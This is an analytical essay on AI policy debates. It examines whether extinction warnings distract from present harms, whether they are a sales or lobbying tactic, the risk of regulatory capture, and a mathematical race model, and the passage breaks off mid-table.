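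Companies can capture regulators as well as auditors, and regulators can fail to act. Khan complains that the FTC isn't using its legal powers. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them. This risk counts against relying on a single agency. State laws, foreign regulators and private lawsuits give an injured person other ways to seek redress, and a company would have to overcome all of them to escape accountability.

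Some governments also want to win the AI race. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, despite progress at a summit with President Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The American government is also a major AI customer. Shultz quotes a researcher who examined redacted Pentagon contracts for The Intercept and said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "far more closely integrated" into military AI than people had understood.

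The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated them. In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. An AI regulator would need to be just as independent of the officials who buy and promote AI. Even the nuclear regulator, however, has no authority over the government's own nuclear weapons.

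## Do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to choose which dangers to deal with first. Ethics critics fear that extinction warnings make present harms a lower priority. This could be true for some audiences but not others, so the claim needs separate tests for individuals, for news media and research funders, and for legislatures.

If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should be less worried about discrimination or job losses than people who don't. News outlets, funders and legislatures would also do less about present harms as they do more about extinction.

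Trends alone can't show that the warnings are the cause. Critics sometimes say that talk of extinction drove up hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Experiments can test for causation, but they are much easier to run on readers than on parliaments.

### What readers worry about

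The best evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

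Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. A negative change would fit the distraction claim.

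| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

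A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

The only fall is in the May ratings of impact, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in June, they found a small rise. Calculated from their figures, the margin of error in June runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight fall but not with one as large as in May.

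The participants did take in the headlines. The extinction group rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. In the June experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These ratings measure beliefs, but attention also includes what people do. Someone could still believe that biased hiring software is common and harmful but stop reading about it or donating to fight it. The experiments also tested people in a single sitting, and the control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page a story about extinction takes space from another story. Hoes's conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make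 people less alert to current ones.

A small survey of students had similar results. Daniel Friedrich ran it as a four-week project for an AI governance course at BlueDot, which teaches people about AI safety and published a summary. Students who first answered questions about AI safety then expressed more support for policies against AI bias. Those who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. The survey deserves much less weight than the Zurich experiments because only 82 people answered, so a few unusual responses could have changed the result, and students may not react as the wider public does.

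Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments since. The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but they held developers about as responsible as before for the harms described in short scenarios. The data were roughly three times as likely if the readers' view of developers hadn't changed as if it had. This is weak evidence against the critics' separate claim that extinction warnings hide human responsibility, because the study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and used different scenarios the second time.

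Polls can't isolate the effect of a warning, but they show whether the two worries coexist. In late September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, AP-NORC polled 2,140 Americans for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

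YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from early 2026, covers technology in general, not only AI. It found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy. Democrats worried more than Republicans about both extinction (46% to 37%) and discrimination (70% to 44%). If worrying about extinction made people worry less about discrimination, the party more worried about extinction should be less worried about discrimination, though party differences have many other causes.

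People don't seem to have a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide between extinction and present harms. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

Extinction warnings may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. Partly by testing messages on 1,063 people, they found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

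### Why institutions may behave differently

A person can easily worry about two problems at once, but a legislative committee can prepare only so many bills. If it has enough staff for ten in a session and takes on two about catastrophic risk, two others have to wait, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before. A legislator who has called in favours to pass a bill on frontier models may have none left for a bill on hiring software. Officials also listen to experts, donors and lobbyists, whose priorities can change while the public's stay the same.

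For these reasons, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the Zurich result as evidence only against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the same study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

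The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had limited room on its agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. In *Attention on existential risk from AI*, Grunewald (2023) counts this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out present harms, despite working in AI governance and being closer to the safety camp. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is a fair defence as long as those bodies do so.

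### News coverage and grants

Extinction is a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm or risk from AI and to sort them by subject. Societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.2%. At least one present harm, environmental damage, received less coverage than existential risks, appearing in 1.9%.

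The figure depends heavily on the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers applied a different scheme to news from six countries over the same period and put 20.0% of American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". But that category also covers ordinary unreliability. Within it, left-leaning outlets focused on chatbots' weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote more about the end of humanity. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 20.2% of American articles, and economic and environmental harms for 37.3%.

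Both counts have flaws. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they found, and in the 27-country study the language model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. More importantly, totals for a whole period can't show displacement, which would require checking month by month whether stories about discrimination become scarcer when stories about extinction multiply. The counts also end almost two years before September 2026, when extinction was probably in the news more than ever.

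Grunewald ran a test of this kind on Google searches, after interest in existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches about AI and copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. For most other topics and people, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The calculation assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that this assumption is unlikely to hold.

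There is even less data on funding. Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, also rose, from about $330,000 to $550,000. But the list shows no renewal of MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to DAIR from 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms.

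The extinction warnings of 2023 didn't cause an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics, but foundations take months to decide on grants, and the list ends that year. There are no good data since then on what funders have spent on each kind of risk, so nobody can say with confidence whether spending on one has grown at the other's expense.

### Laws passed in 2025 and 2026

Legislatures leave better records. Most AI laws in the United States come from the states, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 159 state laws in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026. Only a handful are about catastrophic risk, and these mostly require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. The table combines Babwah Brennen's findings with those in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026),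 a review by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to early summer |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Laws in California and New York | 14 more laws, from over 100 bills |
| Sexual deepfakes and digital likenesses | Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act; several state laws | More state laws, including two in Washington |
| Discrimination in automated decisions such as hiring | Colorado delayed its 2024 law | Colorado replaced it with a much weaker one |
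| Privacy and surveillance at work | No count | A California bill passed one chamber |
| Frontier models | Laws in California and New York | Illinois law; whistleblower protection in Connecticut |

The states that passed frontier laws have also acted on present harms. California and New York passed the first companion-chatbot laws in the same year as their frontier laws, and in June 2026 New York's Senate approved a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination. Connecticut put its whistleblower protection in the same law as its rules on chatbots and children's safety. These may simply be states that legislate a lot, so the pattern doesn't prove that one kind of law helps the other, but it suggests that frontier laws don't do much to crowd out laws on present harms.

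Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the growth in bills doesn't settle the matter. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 1,200 in 2025, and Engine counts more than 1,500 in 2026. But the states had passed slightly fewer AI laws by July 1, 2026 than by the same date in 2025. Time to pass laws therefore seems scarce, but three full frontier laws in two years can't have used much of it, even if each took as much work as ten simpler ones.

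Counting laws also gives a warning label on a chatbot the same weight as a ban on discrimination, and the critics can point to a real loss in protection against discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination by their AI systems. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a law based on notices and disclosure. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination that year.

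Extinction warnings don't appear to have caused that collapse. Engine attributes Colorado's retreat to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined and a court order that suspended enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered officials to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome, but he said in the same order that federal law should not override state rules on child safety or data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards those subjects. If another issue displaced discrimination on the agenda, it was more likely the danger chatbots pose to children, which is also a present harm, than the risk of extinction.

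Legislators have acted boldly on chatbots. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support, and anyone harmed can sue for $150,000. Whittaker's question about whose injuries count as urgent still applies, because legislators in both parties have sponsored protections for teenagers who use chatbots but mostly not for job applicants rejected by algorithms.

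Most state legislatures had adjourned by July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and before the September warnings. Their 2027 sessions will be the first in which lawmakers can consider those events when deciding how to divide their time.

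## Are the warnings a sales or lobbying tactic?

Those lawmakers will hear many of the warnings from people who work or have worked for AI companies. Whether the warnings are marketing or lobbying depends on whether the speakers believe them, whether the warnings earn their companies money, and whether the rules they ask for would hurt smaller rivals. These don't always go together. An executive could fear extinction, lose customers by mentioning it, and still ask for a law that keeps competitors out. Another could believe none of the warnings and support a law that burdens only the largest companies.

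### Do the speakers believe it?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the warnings are not a sales or lobbying tactic in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He says that experts without company ties are just as worried as those who have them, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Amodei's best evidence that his warnings aren't a tactic is his history. A 62-page document from October 2013 records him debating with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI developers could be brought to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually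 work with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Much of Amodei's September 2026 plan is already there, nine years before Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So the executives can't have invented the danger to sell products, because they had none to sell at the time. But they could have started playing it up or down since then, now that they have companies to protect.

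Alexander also points to people who risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions too. People rarely risk that much money to say something they don't believe. But this is evidence only about the people who left, since colleagues who share their fears and stay have made no such sacrifice.

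Even some of the companies' harshest critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026) says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings aren't just marketing hype, but that insiders' belief in them is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He adds that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community. If he is even roughly right, many of these people learned the same arguments from the same few writers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

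### What other AI researchers think

A survey of people outside that community would therefore be more useful. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. He says most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. The second figure is weak evidence of concern about extinction, since someone who worries only about unreliable software could also want more safety research.

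Alexander cites the survey without giving its response rate or median estimate. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, has published both for the 2023 round, which asked nearly the same questions. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 researchers replied, or 15% of those invited. Each answered one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% on two versions and 10% on the third.

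If over half gave at least 10% in 2024, the median must have been at least 10%. Either researchers had become more worried, or Alexander is quoting the version of the question that already drew the highest answers. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave a chance "greater than 10%". Since no version had a median above 10%, the higher figure must include people who answered exactly 10%, despite that wording.

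The survey had a 15% response rate, so it could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5%. This comparison supports Alexander better than the figures he quotes do, because it suggests that a company salary isn't what makes people take the risk seriously.

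Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction may influence the answers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, and got very different results.

| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
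|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | One thing that most worries you |
| Result | Median of 5%, or 10% on one version | 3% named existential risk |

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%), though another 4% named alignment and control. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4.3% of the people they invited, so their survey is more exposed than the one they criticise to the same kind of bias.

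The two results don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud. But neither result supports Alexander's claim that outside experts are "just as concerned". Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within a decade, while the typical researcher in 2023 said 5%, even on a version of the question that allowed a hundred years. Most researchers outside the companies seem to take the risk seriously but to be less frightened than the insiders who make the news.

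Their views may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Alexander's individual examples are mixed too. Hinton, who has put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 50%, had worked at Google for a decade before he left to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is a better example of an outsider because he has spent most of his career at a university. Alexander makes a fair point about incentives when he notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount reassurance from LeCun and Huang.

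### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that over 1,100 employees signed, provides evidence about people who stayed. It asks for ways to slow automated AI development and warns that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It doesn't mention extinction, although some signatories do in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

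The site later counted 1,171 signatories. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the list on July 28, when it had 1,134. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly half came from a company whose head had signed, where signing carried little risk and may even have looked good. But 267 people signed anonymously and so got no public credit.

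Signing the statement also required very little sacrifice, since it asks the government to help prepare for a slowdown that may never happen and commits none of the signatories or their employers to slowing down. The signatures are good evidence that the worry extends well beyond executives and press offices, but they are weaker evidence of conviction than giving up $2 million.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

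A sincere warning can still be good for business. Writing in Fortune, Serazio argues that an AI warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that such warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and a technology that could end humanity sounds powerful enough to justify the investment. He suggests that it also sounds capable of everyday tasks such as handling email.

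His main evidence about the past is that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the warnings of March 2023, but the release of ChatGPT could explain the investment at least as well.

Serazio also studied more than seventy recent AI commercials, and his findings seem to count against his argument. Their themes included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and other advertisements he mentions show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In their own advertising, companies apparently prefer to make AI look helpful and familiar. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect some advertisements to use it.

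The claim that warnings help sell AI is more plausible for investors than for customers. An investor might pay more for a small share of something that could transform the world, even at some risk of catastrophe. A hospital or bank choosing an AI agent mostly wants to know that it will follow instructions, so a warning that developers could lose control of such agents is a reason to hesitate. A company can also impress either group by showing what its models can do, for instance by publishing a new mathematical proof, without warning that the next model might kill people.

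Share prices give only a rough test. AI shares fell during the September warnings, when successful advertising should have raised them, but investors may have been reacting to the threat of regulation or to something else. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so other companies' share prices can't show whether investors valued these two more or less. A better test would compare what private investors and business customers offered the two companies before and after the warnings.

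Public opinion doesn't suggest a successful campaign either. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls don't measure sales, since people do use products they distrust. But CNBC reported that Anthropic's share-offering documents would list a backlash against AI as a risk for investors. Lawyers put almost anything conceivable into such lists, so this shows only that Anthropic thought the backlash might hurt its business.

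On this evidence, the warnings probably help the companies with some investors and hurt them with parts of the public, but nobody has shown which effect is larger. The companies might also profit from the warnings through their effect on the law.

### How the airlines captured their regulator

The usual American example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A company that wanted to start a major airline needed its permission, and existing airlines could argue that there was no need for another. In 40 years the board never approved a new major long-distance airline. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California were outside its control, and they charged much less for trips of similar length. When Congress moved to deregulate fares and routes in 1978, most of the large airlines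 opposed it.

The board's rules harmed the public because they kept new competitors out, not simply because they were strict. The existing airlines fought to keep the rules because they shut out competitors. An AI law should raise the same suspicion if it requires newcomers to get permission that the leading companies already have or can get much more easily.

In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson predicts that if Congress creates an approval process based on model size, Anthropic will pass it and start-ups won't. He adds that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% at one that takes in $50 million.

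### Size thresholds

The state laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties. California's law requires only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before entering the market. Anthropic, whose revenue is well above the threshold, supported both laws, so it was asking for duties that would fall on itself and its largest rivals but not on start-ups.

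These laws are therefore poor examples of regulatory capture, although a revenue threshold can't remove every advantage established companies have. A developer whose revenue has just passed $500 million must do roughly the same paperwork as one a hundred times larger. The companies that wrote the first safety frameworks also have a head start in complying, and officials may come to judge other companies by their practices.

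The threshold also protects small companies, though it reduces safety somewhat. A developer with billions from investors but nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence in its early years, could train a very capable model while staying below the revenue limit. Lawmakers could close that gap by also counting what a developer spends on training. But the newest and best-funded competitors would then have to comply before earning anything, which would make Erickson's objection more relevant.

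Whether a rule favours the leading companies depends on its details, as a comparison of some existing and proposed rules suggests.

| Rule | Who it probably costs most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks above $500 million in revenue | The largest developers | Smaller ones are exempt |
| Outside audits for every developer | Small developers | The cost grows more slowly than revenue |
| Approval before release, based on model size | New competitors and open-weight developers | A newcomer may run out of money while it waits, and nobody can recall downloaded weights |
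| A waiting period after each advance of the frontier | The leading developer | Companies further behind wouldn't trigger it |
| An agreement among leading companies to slow down | Customers and companies outside the agreement | Members could use it to protect their position |
| Full liability for harm | Developers with many users and large assets | They cause more claims and can afford to pay them |

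Amodei has asked for rules from both ends of this list. The waiting period would hurt Anthropic most while it leads. Compulsory outside testing and the power to block a release could hurt a poorer rival more, unless the law exempted that rival or the government paid. Erickson complained in September that Amodei's essay left out liability, which would cost Anthropic money. Amodei partly answered this in November by saying that complying with new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But keeping existing liability is easier to accept than the tougher liability Karpf wants.

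### An antitrust exemption

The antitrust waiver is the request most open to abuse. American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers would have to keep paying for the old ones, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade. Amodei wants the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", because no company wants to slow down alone and an agreement could expose them all to prosecution.

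Sacks, quoted by Erickson, replied that the companies should stop pretending that antitrust law has to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, have different politics from Sacks. In an article in the Washington Monthly's series on monopoly, they propose their own way to structure safety talks until the country has what they consider real leadership.

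The companies can probably exchange information about attacks and security flaws already, since the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Justice Department also lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. These options might be enough for companies that only wanted to compare safety tests. But an agreement on how fast to improve their products is much closer to what the law forbids, so Amodei's request isn't obviously a pretext.

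A broad exemption would still be dangerous. Companies that meet regularly to discuss speed could easily move on to prices, salaries or dealing with a troublesome newcomer. Even an agreement limited to speed could preserve the companies' current ranking, because a leader that slows down along with its closest rivals stays ahead. Congress could reduce these risks by limiting the exemption to named safety measures, having officials attend the meetings, publishing the agreements and setting an early expiry date. If the companies rejected such limits, critics would have much better evidence of a cartel.

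The government could also limit the pace of AI development itself. Companies then wouldn't need to agree on a limit with each other, and outsiders could challenge it in court or in Congress. Noah (2026) recommends something similar in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, where he says that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to devise it.

### Political money on both sides

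AI companies and investors fund both sides of the political fight over AI safeguards. If extinction warnings were the industry's lobbying strategy, its political money should mostly support people who want to act on them. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

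These are only the sums announced publicly at the start of two longer campaigns, so we can't tell from them which side has spent more overall. But they do show that the industry has no single policy. Even leaders of the same company can disagree. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against strict rules, while its chief scientist signed the statement asking the government to prepare for a slowdown.

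Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups have used social media since Coxon's resignation to promote the claim that safety warnings are a corporate plot. He says they want the public to think AI is best left unregulated. Johnston is an AI safety campaigner himself, and he concedes that many well-funded groups also work hard to spread warnings about AI. The ethics critics made their case years before this campaign and want more regulation, so the campaign's motives don't discredit them. But readers who see the accusation in 2026 can't assume that the person making it has no commercial interest.

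### What sincerity can't settle

Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions in which some people support a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. Bruce Yandle coined it in 1983 to describe support for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because anyone buying alcohol on a Sunday had to buy it from them. Nobody could judge the effect of such a law by whether the Baptists were sincere. A frontier-model law could likewise attract people who fear extinction and people who want fewer competitors, and the same AI company can employ both.

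Whether the warnings are sincere still matters. An honest witness's account of events inside a company deserves more weight than a salesperson's, and someone who believes in a danger is more likely to make sacrifices to prevent it. Alexander's evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that Amodei and the employees who resigned are simply lying. Readers should therefore answer their arguments about the risk instead of dismissing them as advertising.

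However, sincere people can be wrong about the danger, or right about it and wrong about what to do. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. If so, those decisions would do just as much damage whether or not the fear is sincere.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related criticism of Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares an American entrepreneur's openly domineering plan for AI with one that Alexander defends, in which careful companies get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin finds the second plan much more thoughtful in tone, but says the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate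 to get the most powerful AI first. Whichever group succeeded, someone in another country or at a smaller company would face the same concentration of power, and would need a way to restrain it that doesn't depend on the winners' intentions.

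## When does a careful competitor make a race safer?

A careful company that joins a race to build powerful AI may finish before a careless rival, which makes a disaster less likely. But it also gives its rivals one more competitor to beat, and they may drop some precautions to stay ahead. Amodei's race-to-the-top argument depends on rivals becoming more careful instead. Mathematical models of such races show what each side of the debate has to assume, but they can't show what rivals actually did.

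### Racing to the Precipice

In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (A journal published the paper in 2016.) The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.
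- s is a team's level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much teams mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Each team scores c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster.

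Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and one team considers cutting its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ on average. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a chance of 1/n, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

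s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of a disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises it because a team's own recklessness matters only if that team wins. In a larger field, each team is less likely to win, but the gain from cutting corners stays the same. More enmity also raises the chance of a disaster because winning is then worth more.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

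| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its level of precaution equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

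As an exception, extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The finding about knowledge also depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In this version, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, the main effect of making them public is that competitors who discover a large gap compete less hard.

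### Adding a team that never cuts corners

All the teams in the original model have the same attitudes, so the result about extra teams doesn't directly apply to an unusually careful one. But we can add such a team and solve the model again.

With µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two ordinary teams that know nobody's capability each set their precautions at s = 0.75, so the chance of a disaster is 25%. Adding a third ordinary team would raise it to 50%. If the third team instead always chooses s = 1, it can never cause a disaster, but the ordinary teams, knowing this, cut their precautions to about 0.64. The careful team wins about 15% of the time, yet the chance of a disaster still rises from 25% to 31%, because the other two win the remaining 85% with weaker precautions.

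A perfectly safe entrant doesn't always raise the total risk. With µ = 0.75 and e = 0.5, the risk with two ordinary teams is again 25%, but adding the careful team lowers it to 24%.

### How much more reckless can rivals become?

An invented example shows how to compare the two effects. Suppose that without a careful entrant the chance of a disaster is 20%. The entrant would win 30% of the time, with a 10% chance of a disaster if it did. Call the risk when a rival wins r. The total risk after entry is:

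0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × r

This is below 20% only if r stays below about 24.3%.

| Rivals' risk after entry (r) | Total risk | Effect of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5% | Rivals copy the entrant's care, a true race to the top |
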